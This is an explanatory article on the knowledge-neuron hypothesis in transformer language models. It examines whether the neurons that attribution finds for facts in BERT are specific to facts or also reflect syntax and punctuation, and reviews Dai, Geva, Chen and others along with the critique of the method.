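# Do knowledge neurons store only facts, or also syntax and punctuation?

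## Neurons in a language model and the idea that they hold knowledge

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text, and a neuron is one of the many thousands of numbers it computes to get those probabilities. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, reported that a handful of neurons in a model called BERT express particular facts, such as the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, and named them knowledge neurons. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, later ran the same kind of search on a point of English grammar and found a similarly small group of neurons. The name suggests that these neurons handle facts, and whether it is accurate depends on what a neuron is and how it affects the model's output.

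### From text to a predicted word

A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each token, including the full stop, is an entry in a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a Google model from 2018, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word across 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained their model to fill gaps instead. They picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, hid most of them behind a special mask token, and had the model recover the originals from the words on both sides. GPT-2 can use only the words to the left, which matters for grammar. In "Carl cures __ horses", the choice between "that" and "those" depends on "horses",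 which comes after the gap, so BERT can use it but GPT-2 cannot.

Both models are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of blocks. The base version of BERT uses vectors of 768 numbers and has 12 blocks. Each block adds to the vector rather than overwriting it, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

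A block makes two additions. The attention part moves information between positions: for each token it computes a set of weights over the other tokens and adds in a weighted mix of what their vectors contain. This is how anything about Ireland can reach the blank at the end of "The capital of Ireland is __". The feed-forward layer (many papers call it the MLP) then processes each position separately, with no access to the neighbours. Leaving out some normalisation steps, one block computes

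x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + FFN(x′)

where x is the residual stream on the way in and x″ is what the next block receives. After the last block the model takes the dot product of the finished vector with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

### What counts as a neuron

For the feed-forward layer Dai and colleagues give the formula

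FFN(H) = gelu(H W₁) W₂

H holds the vectors that arrive from attention, one row per token. The matrix W₁ expands each row from 768 numbers to 3,072. The gelu function then acts on each number separately, leaving large positive ones almost unchanged and pushing strongly negative ones close to zero. W₂ brings the row back to 768 numbers so that it can be added to the residual stream.

A neuron is one of the 3,072 numbers after gelu and before W₂. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the word only for these values and calls coordinates elsewhere in the network "units" or "dimensions". BERT-base has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in total. Each neuron takes a new value, its activation, at every token position. For fill-in-the-blank tasks, Dai and colleagues look at the activations at the blank.

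Ferrando and colleagues argue that individual neurons are more likely to have meanings of their own because gelu acts on each of the vector's 3,072 coordinates separately. Without gelu, one could rotate the coordinates by any rotation matrix O and undo the rotation inside W₂, since H W₁ W₂ = (H W₁ O)(O⁻¹ W₂). The output would be identical, so there would be no more reason to study a single coordinate than any mixture of coordinates. Gelu removes this freedom, but it doesn't guarantee that each neuron has its own meaning. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for locating and steering what models compute, points out that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts.

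### The feed-forward layer as a memory

The idea that feed-forward neurons store something goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Their starting point is a regrouping of the formula. Take a single token, with vector h. Let kᵢ be the part of W₁ that feeds neuron i, and vᵢ the part of W₂ that neuron i feeds. For BERT-base the layer then computes

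mᵢ = gelu(h · kᵢ)

FFN(h) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₃₀₇₂v₃₀₇₂

The regrouping leaves the arithmetic unchanged but shows that each neuron has two vectors of its own. The key kᵢ determines how strongly the neuron responds to the incoming text, and the neuron then adds the value vᵢ to the residual stream in proportion to its activation mᵢ. In their illustration, one key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and the matching value puts most of its weight on the word "while".

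Researchers had earlier built key-value memories into neural networks on purpose. In those memories, a softmax makes the coefficients add up to one, so a larger coefficient for one stored item leaves less for the others. A feed-forward layer has no such constraint, and hundreds of its neurons can be active at once.

The follow-up by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, shows most clearly how a value makes words more or less likely. Adding mᵢvᵢ, the neuron's activation times its value, to the residual stream multiplies a word's probability, before rescaling, by exp(mᵢ(e · vᵢ)), where e is the word's output vector. If the activation is 2, a word whose dot product with the value is 0.5 gets a factor of about 2.7, and a word with a dot product of −0.5 gets about 0.37. Each neuron therefore has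 a fixed ranking of the entire vocabulary, and its activation sets the size of the effect. This calculation assumes that the value goes straight to the output. In a real model, later blocks also process the result, so the calculation is a rough guide at best for neurons in the lower layers.

### What the keys respond to

Geva and colleagues studied which patterns the keys detect in a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They sampled 10 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, 160 in all. For each neuron, they computed the activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training data ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25, and labelled each pattern "shallow" if it was a string of words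 and "semantic" if it was a topic.

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the retrieved texts fitted at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, often just a shared last word. One neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", whether the word meant footballers or replacements. In layers 10 to 16, most patterns were semantic. A neuron in layer 13 responded to text that breaks off inside a range of times ("between 3 pm and 7"), and one in layer 16 responded to texts about television shows that had no wording in common.

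The paper prints all 25 texts for one neuron in layer 5. Twenty-one of them end in "press". Some are about pressing a button, some about press conferences, and one about a wrestling move. Three of the twenty-one also got the label "press/news related", as did one text that ends in "news", so the neuron counts as both shallow and semantic.

The annotation is limited because one person labelled each neuron, and only from its strongest triggers. It therefore doesn't show what the neuron does at moderate activations, which account for most of its activity. Geva and colleagues also ran a check that needed no human judgement. For 100 neurons per layer, they deleted the first, the last or a random token from each neuron's top 50 triggers and measured the change in activation. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, but its effect was smaller in the upper layers,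 as one would expect if the lower layers respond mainly to the most recent words.

### What the values promote

The evidence on values is thinner. For each neuron, Geva and colleagues compared the word its value ranks highest with the word that followed the neuron's strongest trigger. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The idea that a key responds to a context and its value predicts the next word therefore holds for only a small minority of neurons near the top of the network.

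In one clear case, the value of a neuron in layer 15 ranks "part" highest, and 92% of that neuron's top 50 triggers do continue with "part", as in "owing in large part". Another neuron promotes "line" after phrases like "one ship of the". These are stock phrases rather than knowledge about the world, such as what the capital of Ireland is.

Single neurons usually don't determine a prediction. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top word of any single neuron. When a neuron's top word did match the layer's, the target was a common function word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may "cache" very frequent patterns. If so, function words are among the best candidates for storage in a single neuron.

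The 2022 follow-up by Geva and colleagues also found grammatical patterns. Annotators read the 30 words that each sampled value promotes most and could label the patterns they saw as "syntactic". One value in GPT-2 promotes "which", "whose", "whom", "where" and "who", and another, in the Wikipedia model, promotes adverbs such as "largely" and "rapidly". Most of the patterns were semantic, such as a value that promotes words for drinks. Annotators could fit only 37% of the promoted words in GPT-2 to any pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. Geva and colleagues also found that under 2% of the values in each model were active mostly on very short inputs or when the next token was easy to guess, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

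Researchers still use the key-value reading, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), a paper on how models do sums, builds on it. The reading also applies to the gated feed-forward layers in many newer models, where a second input matrix scales each activation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested it on models including Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. The paper compared the original neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to break activations into simpler parts. One test measured how well a classifier could detect a property such as sentiment from the activations. Llama-3.1's neurons scored 0.876 and the autoencoder features 0.879, but an untrained Llama with random weights scored 0.837. So neurons compare well with the leading alternative,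 but a classifier can detect a property in a model's activations even if the model hasn't learned to store it.

### Facts, grammar and full stops

Dai and colleagues started from the key-value reading and hypothesized that these memories store factual knowledge and that particular neurons express it. Niu and colleagues call the resulting view the knowledge neuron thesis, which holds that models recall facts from feed-forward weights that work like a key-value memory. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a version of the thesis without individual neurons, in which the layer's whole pattern of activations is a single key that W₂ maps to a single value. In that version, it makes little sense to ask what any one neuron is for.

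The word "factual" was new. Geva and colleagues had published patterns that included word endings, topics and set phrases, but they did not label facts separately. They called a pattern "semantic" if the texts shared a subject, which is a much weaker condition than storing a true statement about that subject. Three kinds of content need to be distinguished here, each with its own fill-in-the-blank example.

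A fact is something true about the world that the rules of a language don't determine. For example, "Dublin" correctly completes "The capital of Ireland is __", but someone who speaks perfect English could still get it wrong. Dai and colleagues write such a fact as a triple of head, relation and tail: (Ireland, capital, Dublin).

Syntax is the set of rules by which words combine into grammatical sentences. In "Carl cures __ horses", an example from Niu and colleagues, "those" is grammatical and "that" is not, regardless of any facts about Carl or the horses. The two versions form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one feature and only one is grammatical.

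A punctuation convention is a rule about which mark goes where. For example, "She went home__" needs a full stop if the sentence ends there. This convention overlaps with syntax because the full stop also marks the end of a grammatical unit.

BERT has the same task whether the missing token is "Dublin", "those" or a full stop. It has to raise the probability of one token out of about 30,000, and its feed-forward neurons contribute by adding their values to the residual stream. A procedure that scores neurons by their contribution to the right answer can therefore run on all three, so the few neurons it returns for "The capital of Ireland is __" may not be specific to facts.

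## How attribution finds knowledge neurons and tries to filter out syntax

To find the neurons for a fact, Dai and colleagues write the fact as several fill-in-the-blank prompts, score every neuron on each prompt, and keep the neurons that score highly on most of them. They added the last step because they expected the scores alone to pick up some neurons for syntax and wording. Whether this step excludes those neurons depends on what the prompts have in common besides the fact.

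Dai and colleagues described the method in a 2021 preprint, then changed the settings and controls in a revised paper published in 2022 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

### From a fact to a set of prompts

For a triple such as (Azerbaijan, capital, Baku), a prompt states the head and the relation and leaves the tail blank, as in "The capital of Azerbaijan is __". The method tracks the probability BERT assigns to "Baku". For simplicity, Dai and colleagues used only answers that fit in a single blank.

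The prompts come from ParaRel, a collection that Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* to test whether a model gives the same answer when someone rewords the question. ParaRel has 328 patterns for 38 relations, such as "[X] died in [Y]." and "[X] expired at [Y]." for place of death. Some patterns came from earlier collections, some came from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, and annotators wrote the rest. Dai and colleagues kept the 34 relations with at least four patterns, and for the preprint they sampled 50 facts from each relation.

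### Scoring each neuron

The score measures how much a neuron contributes to the probability of the correct answer. Take a prompt x with correct answer y*, and pick one neuron. Let w̄ be its actual activation at the blank, and let P(w) be the probability of y* when the neuron is fixed at some other value w. The attribution score is

Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

where P′ is the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes as the activation changes. As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron's activation goes from zero to its actual value, and the integral adds up the gradients along the way. The technique is called integrated gradients, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in 2017 for tracing a network's output to its inputs.

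The gradient at a neuron's actual activation could understate its contribution. If the neuron has already done much to raise the probability of "Baku" close to 1, a little more activation changes almost nothing, so the gradient is near zero. Integrating the gradient from zero activation up to the actual activation includes the neuron's effect on that earlier rise in probability.

A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly, so Dai and colleagues approximate it with m = 20 steps:

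Attr ≈ (w̄/m) × [P′(w̄/m) + P′(2w̄/m) + … + P′(w̄)]

As an invented example, suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0. The procedure computes the gradient at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.0, averages the twenty gradients and multiplies the average by 2.0. If the average is 0.03, the score is 0.06.

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), so the score is the probability of the correct answer minus what it would be with the neuron at zero. A score of 0.06 means that the neuron adds about six percentage points to that probability.

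The formula works for any answer y*, factual or not, and a neuron can score well even if its effect isn't specific to that answer. BERT's probabilities add up to one, so lowering the probability of "the" and "a" at the blank raises the probability of "Baku" and every other noun. A neuron that promotes city names in general will score well on a question about Azerbaijan's capital, even if it doesn't change how likely "Baku" is relative to "Vienna".

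The score also doesn't depend on BERT answering correctly. In the preprint, BERT's accuracy on places of birth was 2.62%. A neuron for a place of birth may therefore raise the probability of an answer that BERT would not have given.

### The threshold and the refining step

Attribution scores each of BERT's 36,864 neurons on each prompt. In the published version, Dai and colleagues keep the neurons that score above 0.2 times the highest score for that prompt. Because this cut-off is relative, at least one neuron passes whenever any neuron has a positive score, however small.

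Dai and colleagues call the neurons that pass the cut-off "coarse" knowledge neurons. They write that some of these are "false-positive" neurons that express "syntactic or lexical information" instead of facts. To remove the false positives, they compare prompts that express the same fact in different wordings. They argue that prompts with enough variety in syntax and vocabulary won't have the same false positives, but should share the neurons for the fact. They therefore keep only neurons that pass the cut-off on a large share of the prompts. The published version starts at 70% and adjusts the share until between two and five neurons remain.

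The choice of these settings varies. The preprint used a cut-off of 0.3 and kept neurons that more than half of the prompts shared. In a replication by other programmers, the evaluation script, *pararel_evaluate.py*, sets both the cut-off and the required share of prompts to 0.3 by default.

Because the procedure adjusts the share of prompts a neuron must respond to until two to five neurons remain, it will find a few neurons for each fact whether the model concentrates the fact in those neurons or spreads it over hundreds. When too many neurons pass, the procedure raises the share, and neurons that respond to every prompt are the most likely to remain. A factual neuron that doesn't respond to one oddly worded prompt could therefore be removed before a neuron that responds to a format common to all the prompts.

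### How a cue that isn't factual can pass the filter

An example with invented scores shows how refining works and where it can fail. It uses a fact from the preprint, that the composer Kurt Schwertsik was born in Vienna, and five wordings of that fact. The wordings are ParaRel patterns for place of birth listed in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), with a full stop added to the end of each. That paper uses patterns with the blank at the end because it studies models that read only from left to right, so the five are more alike than a random selection would be.

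Suppose that three neurons respond to these prompts:

- Neuron A raises the probability of "Vienna" when the text is about where Schwertsik comes from.
- Neuron B responds to the word "originally" and promotes place names after it.
- Neuron C responds to a blank just before a full stop and promotes nouns, since "the" and "a" can't end a sentence.

| Prompt | A | B | C | Cut-off (0.2 × highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
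| Kurt Schwertsik was born in __. | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Kurt Schwertsik is originally from __. | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.016 |
| Kurt Schwertsik was originally from __. | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.018 |
| Kurt Schwertsik originated from __. | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Kurt Schwertsik originates from __. | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.012 |
| Share of prompts passed | 100% | 40% | 100% | |

Neuron B passes for only two of the five prompts, so refining removes it, as Dai and colleagues intended. Neuron C passes for all five and stays. The two remaining neurons are within the permitted range, so the procedure stops and reports A and C as the knowledge neurons for Schwertsik's place of birth, even though C is unrelated to Schwertsik or Vienna.

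The filter can still keep a neuron that responds to a cue in the wording. Four of the five prompts have "from" just before the blank, so a neuron that responds to "from" would pass on 80% of them, above the 70% threshold.

Refining keeps only what the prompts have in common, which includes the fact but also the head's name, the kind of word that fits the blank, and often the punctuation around it. Testing the same wordings with other facts would help to separate these. For example, a neuron that passes for both "Kurt Schwertsik was born in __." and the same sentence about someone born in Paris can't be specific to Schwertsik. The to-do list of the replication, *knowledge-neurons*, includes negative examples of this kind.

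### How varied the prompts are

The argument for refining depends on "enough" variety in ParaRel's patterns. The average relation has 8.63 patterns, with 4.74 distinct syntactic forms and 6.03 distinct choices of words. That is nearly two patterns for each syntactic form.

Elazar and colleagues also classified how the wordings differed in a sample of 100 pairs, counting some pairs in more than one category. The most common change, in 41 pairs, was to replace a word or phrase with a synonym. Sixteen pairs differed in function words such as "of" or "who", ten in tense, and seven in whether the verb was active or passive. Replacing "died in" with "expired at" changes the vocabulary but leaves the blank between a preposition and a full stop.

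In 16 of the 26 patterns (62%) that the paper prints to illustrate these changes, the answer slot comes directly before the final full stop. The 26 aren't a random sample of the 328 patterns, so the percentage is only a rough guide. It is a little below the 70% threshold that refining starts from, but the slot's position varies by relation. For place of death, developer, headquarters, record label and shared borders, the answer comes directly before the full stop in both printed patterns. For official language, it does so in "The official language of [X] is [Y]." but not in "The official language of [X] is the [Y] language."

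Dai and colleagues print their examples without full stops, and the answer comes last in seven of the preprint's nine templates. If the full stop was also missing from BERT's input, the end-of-input marker would be the shared cue instead.

Some relations also include facts whose answer appears in the head's name. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, found nine ParaRel relations in which the head and the tail overlap in more than 20% of the facts, such as the fact that Nokia produces the Nokia N9. They suspect that models can answer such questions with a simple heuristic, without any knowledge of the product. Every rewording contains the name "Nokia N9", so a neuron that promotes repeating part of a name would pass the filter no matter how much the syntax varied.

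### Whether rewordings share neurons

Refining also assumes that a model handles different wordings of a fact in the same way, so that the neurons for the fact recur. BERT's answers give some reason to doubt this. Even when Elazar and colleagues let BERT-base choose only among the possible answers for each relation, it gave the same answer to both wordings in only 58.5% of pairs.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the assumption on the neurons themselves. They used ParaRel with GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b, all of which predict text from left to right. For each fact, they ran attribution separately on every wording and computed a consistency score, which is the number of neurons found for more than one wording divided by the number found for at least one. They called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed threshold. With Dai and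 colleagues' method, 44% of the facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 60% in LLaMA2 and 84% in LLaMA3. Two other methods for finding neurons gave similar results, and in LLaMA3 all three methods classed the same 77% of the facts as inconsistent.

Those percentages depend on where the threshold is, but the scores are low even for the facts that Chen and colleagues called consistent, averaging 0.21 in GPT-2 and 0.16 in LLaMA3. So around four out of five neurons for these facts appeared for only one wording. In one of their examples, "Christoph Ahlhaus, who has the position of mayor" and "Christoph Ahlhaus, who holds the position of mayor" activate visibly different neurons.

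Chen and colleagues also set the weights of the neurons attributed to one wording of a fact to zero and checked whether the change carried over to the other wordings. In GPT-2, this carryover scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1 for consistent facts, but only 0.09 for inconsistent ones.

None of these models is BERT, and the result may not hold as strongly for it. Still, the findings support Dai and colleagues' suspicion that unrefined neurons depend heavily on wording. They also give less reason to trust the filter. If the neurons that help to produce "mayor" change with the verb, few of them will pass on 70% of the prompts, and neurons that respond to a cue shared by all the prompts will make up more of those the filter keeps.

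### What Dai and colleagues found

The two versions of the paper report similar results with different settings and comparisons:

| | 2021 preprint | 2022 published version |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, as a fraction of the highest score | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share of prompts required | more than 50% | about 70%, adjusted until 2 to 5 neurons remain |
| Neurons per fact | 5.99 | 4.13 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability when the neurons are set to zero | −37.03% | −29.03% |
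| Change when their activation is doubled | +46.42% | +31.17% |
| Comparison | the same neurons, unrelated facts: −0.39% and −0.15% | highly active neurons: about 1% |

The percentages are relative, so if BERT gave "Baku" a probability of 0.40, a 29.03% drop would leave it at about 0.28. The attributed neurons matter, but on average most of the answer's probability remains without them.

The result of suppression follows partly from how the neurons were selected. A neuron's score approximates how much the answer's probability drops when that neuron is set to zero, so setting a group of high-scoring neurons to zero should also lower it. A comparison in the published version is more informative. Dai and colleagues also selected neurons by how active they were instead of by their attribution scores, and changing those neurons moved the probability by only about 1%. Attribution therefore finds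 neurons with much more influence on the answer than activity alone does.

The comparison in the preprint bears more directly on syntax. Dai and colleagues changed the neurons for one fact and found an effect close to zero on an unrelated fact. If the neurons helped BERT to predict nouns in general, or any word before a full stop, the change should have affected the unrelated fact too. They concluded that knowledge neurons are "exclusive to their corresponding factual knowledge". The published abstract is worded more cautiously, describing "preliminary studies" and a positive correlation between the neurons' activation and the expression of the fact.

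The small overlap between facts is further evidence that few neurons left after refining respond to very general cues. In the published version, two facts from different relations share 0.09 neurons on average, so at most 9% of such pairs share any neuron. If a neuron like C in the example above, which responds to nearly any sentence with a blank at the end, often survived refining, many of these pairs would share it. Such neurons are either rare or score too low to pass the cut-off.

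Two facts from the same relation share more neurons, an average of 1.23 out of 4.13. Such facts use the same patterns and need the same kind of answer, and some have the same answer. The shared neurons could therefore respond to the relation ("this is about where someone was born"), to the kind of word needed ("a city goes here") or to recurring phrases in the patterns. The overlap figures are consistent with all three.

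An example in the preprint suggests that some neurons respond to the kind of answer. Neuron 1122 in layer 10 is on the lists for both Baku as the capital of Azerbaijan and Vienna as Schwertsik's place of birth. These facts have different subjects and relations, but both answers are cities. The neuron isn't on the list for English as the official language of the Solomon Islands. It isn't exclusive to one fact, but three facts are too few to show what it does.

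Dai and colleagues then used neurons that several facts share to erase whole relations. For each of four relations, they took the neurons that belonged to at least five facts and overwrote their values with the vector for an unknown word. Overwriting 27 neurons lowered BERT's accuracy on where people worked from 32.40% to 12.80%, and overwriting 18 lowered its accuracy on citizenship from 43.33% to 26.44%. BERT also became somewhat worse at prompts about other relations. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by about 14% after they erased work locations and by 2% to 7% after they erased each of the other three relations. These neurons matter to a whole group of facts, so they can't be what distinguishes one fact in the group from another.

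In a smaller demonstration, Dai and colleagues changed individual answers by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the neurons' values and adding the new one's. After they edited four neurons, BERT completed "Steve Jobs works for __" with "Apple" instead of "Microsoft". Even if the neurons influence the answer, they may not have stored it before the edit.

### When the neurons are active

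Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on text from outside ParaRel. For the preprint, they collected sentences through the Bing search engine and compared the average activation of each fact's neurons on three kinds of prompt. The average was 0.451 on sentences that contained both the head and the tail (with the tail blanked out), 0.020 on sentences with only the head, and −0.018 on randomly chosen prompts.

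The difference is large, but the prompts differ in more than whether they express the fact. In the sentences with only the head, Dai and colleagues blanked out a random word, such as a verb or an article. In the sentences with both head and tail, they always blanked out the tail, which is usually a name. A neuron that responds to any missing name would show much the same pattern without any connection to the fact.

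A second comparison avoids much of this problem because all the sentences for a given fact contain the same head and tail, and the missing word is always the tail. Dai and colleagues ranked ten such sentences per fact by how strongly they activated that fact's neurons. The neurons for Azerbaijan's capital had an average activation of 9.40 on a sentence stating that Baku is the capital and largest city of Azerbaijan, and 0.54 on "Time for sunrise in Baku – Azerbaijan". For Schwertsik's place of birth, the averages were 4.96 on a sentence about his birth in Vienna and −0.31 on one about his studies at the Vienna Academy of Music.

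This is some of the best evidence in the preprint that the neurons respond to the relation and not just to two names that often occur together. But grammar varies along with meaning. In the sentence about Schwertsik's birth, "Vienna" stands alone after "in", while in the one about his studies it is part of an academy's name. One of the Baku sentences is a full statement, and the other is a fragment of a web page. A neuron that detects words like "capital" or "born" near the blank would also respond more strongly to the sentences that Dai and colleagues expected it to.

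In the published version, Dai and colleagues found most of the attributed neurons in the topmost of BERT's 12 layers. This fits with Geva and colleagues' finding of topical keys in the upper layers, but those layers also contained neurons that promote stock-phrase words such as "part". Neurons that help predict a grammatical ending or a full stop could be concentrated in the same layers.

Dai and colleagues did not, in either version, run the procedure on a blank whose answer depends on grammar or punctuation. They compared facts with other facts, and neurons selected by attribution with highly active neurons. They chose relational facts because these are specific and easy to evaluate, and they noted that the method could apply to other types of knowledge. Without a test on a target such as "those" or a full stop, we cannot tell whether four neurons per answer, a 29% drop and a concentration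 in the upper layers are specific to facts or typical of any token that BERT predicts.

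## What it would mean for a neuron to be specific to facts

The phrase "specific to facts" covers at least four claims, and a result that refutes one may not refute the others. Whether a test on the word "those" or a full stop could count against knowledge neurons therefore depends on which claim is meant.

### Four claims and how to refute them

| Claim | Meaning | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
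| Exclusive search | Attribution finds neurons only when the missing word completes a fact | Attribution finds a similarly small and influential group for "those" or a full stop |
| Exclusive effect | A neuron found for a fact matters only for predicting facts | Setting the neuron to zero changes the probability of "those" or a full stop in unrelated sentences |
| Separate location | Facts and grammar depend on different neurons, or on neurons in different layers | The two groups share far more neurons than chance would produce, or have the same spread across layers |
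| Storage | The neuron holds the information that makes the answer correct | The neuron is just as active and influential when a different answer is correct |

Taken literally, the claim that the search finds neurons only for facts is almost bound to be false, because the relative cut-off lets at least one neuron through for nearly any target. A fair test has to check whether the neurons for "those" are as few as the neurons for a fact, and whether suppressing them has as large an effect.

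The idea that a neuron has an exclusive effect has a strong and a weak version. Dai and colleagues claimed the strong one, that each neuron matters for one fact and not others. The weak version allows a neuron to matter for many facts, but nothing else. Experiments that compare facts with other facts can refute only the strong version. A neuron that promotes city names would meet neither version, because it would also affect "We spent a week in __", where any city would fit.

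A test of whether facts are stored separately from syntax and punctuation should compare the overlap between their neurons with chance. Two random groups of four neurons out of BERT's 36,864 would share about 0.0004 neurons on average, so even a small overlap can be far above chance. Two groups can also share no neurons and still sit in the same layer, so separation by neuron and separation by layer need different tests.

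Storage is the hardest claim to test because a neuron can influence an answer without storing it. For example, *Darkness Visible* (2026) argues that the neurons identified by attribution in GPT-2 Small only route information, because attribution identifies mostly the same neurons for answers as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter".

### A case where the claims come apart

In a hypothetical model, one neuron matters for each of three predictions. Neuron D raises the probability of "Dublin" as the capital of Ireland, neuron T raises the probability of "those" before a plural noun, and neuron S raises the probability of a full stop at the end of a sentence. The table below gives invented probabilities for the correct token when each neuron is set to zero.

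| Neuron set to zero | "Dublin" in "The capital of Ireland is __" | "those" in "Carl cures __ horses" | Full stop in "She went home__" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| T | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| S | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Attribution would give D a score of about 0.25 for "Dublin", T about 0.30 for "those" and S about 0.35 for the full stop. It finds one influential neuron for each target, so exclusive search is false. But D doesn't affect the other two sentences, and if it doesn't affect any other non-factual sentence either, exclusive effect holds for D. So finding neurons for grammar doesn't show that the neurons for facts also handle grammar.

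The opposite can happen too. Suppose hundreds of neurons, including D, each raise the probability of "those" by a fraction of a percentage point. Attribution would find no small, influential group of neurons for "those", but suppressing D would still make the word slightly less likely. Exclusive effect would then be false, even though attribution had found concentrated neurons only for facts.

The table also doesn't show whether D stores the fact. D could hold the link between Ireland and Dublin, or it could strengthen an answer that the attention part has already copied to the blank.

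### Effects on unrelated facts

Most of the available evidence is about whether changing the neurons for one fact leaves other facts unaffected. Soon after the preprint appeared in 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that nothing in it ruled out the neurons doing many other things as well. He accepted that changing about six neurons interferes with one fact, and that they matter more for that fact than for a typical input. But he thought the 0.39% drop in the probability of the correct answer to unrelated facts was large for a change to about 0.02% of the neurons.

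Christiano compared this with dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of the network at each step, so that the network learns not to depend on any particular part. He took the share to be 10%. He estimated that if switching off any group of neurons did as much damage as switching off these six, switching off 10% of all neurons would cut the probability of a correct answer by a factor of 50, yet a model trained with dropout should still work. The preprint's figures give a factor of about 11, since 10% of BERT's neurons is about 615 groups of 5.99, and 615 successive drops of 0.39% leave about 9% of the original probability. That is still a large loss, so the calculation supports his suspicion that these neurons matter more than average for other facts too, though it assumes that the damage compounds evenly from group to group.

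An average is also little guide to individual cases. If suppressing the neurons cut the probability of one unrelated fact in a hundred by 39% and left the other 99 unchanged, the average drop would be 0.39%. A tiny drop for every fact could produce the same average, and would fit the strong version of exclusive effect much better.

Christiano also objected that suppressing the neurons leaves most of the answer's probability intact, so they can't contain all of the model's information about the fact. He also found it unsurprising that the neurons for Azerbaijan's capital respond most to sentences containing the word "capital", since Dai and colleagues had selected them using prompts that combine that word with "Azerbaijan" and "Baku".

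Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had recommended the preprint as probably the most exciting machine learning paper he had read that year. He replied that the effect on unrelated facts looked rather large, and added a note to his recommendation calling Christiano's scepticism reasonable. He still thought that finding the first 40% or so of where a fact is stored would be progress, but he didn't claim that Dai and colleagues had done this. The method worked even on single neurons, which he took as evidence of a real effect, and he noted that further experiments could settle Christiano's doubts.

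EleutherAI, which builds open-source language models, produced the replication whose default settings differ from the paper's. It reproduced the main results on an uncased version of BERT, which ignores capital letters, but suppression affected unrelated facts somewhat more than in the paper. The replication's author suspected that Dai and colleagues had used only facts with different relations for this comparison. The replication had used any other ParaRel entry, which could share the relation or even express the same fact. This explanation is consistent with the finding that facts with the same relation share more neurons, but the author hadn't yet tested it.

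Suppression can also miss an effect if other neurons make up for the loss. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for separate groups of neurons in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b that can each express the same fact. They describe each group as also helping to store other facts. In GPT-2, the probability of the answer generally fell by less than 20% if one group remained active, but typically by 40% to 60% when they suppressed every group. If grammar has similar backups, a small change in "those" after suppressing a fact's neurons wouldn't prove that the neurons have no role in grammar.

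### Neurons for a relation

Facts with the same relation could share neurons because some neurons respond to the relation itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for such neurons in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-2. They used 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a star's constellation, with more than 300 facts each. For each relation, they set aside 50 facts for testing and turned the rest into questions like "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:", keeping only those the model answered correctly.

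Instead of using attribution, they averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of a question and measured how well this average distinguished questions about one relation from questions about the others. For each relation, they kept the 3,000 neurons that did this best. They also defined "neuron" more broadly than Dai and colleagues, counting the outputs of all three matrices in Llama's feed-forward layers. By this count the smaller model has 835,584 neurons, so 3,000 is about 0.36% of them. Most of the selected neurons were in the middle layers, whereas Dai and colleagues found theirs near the top of BERT.

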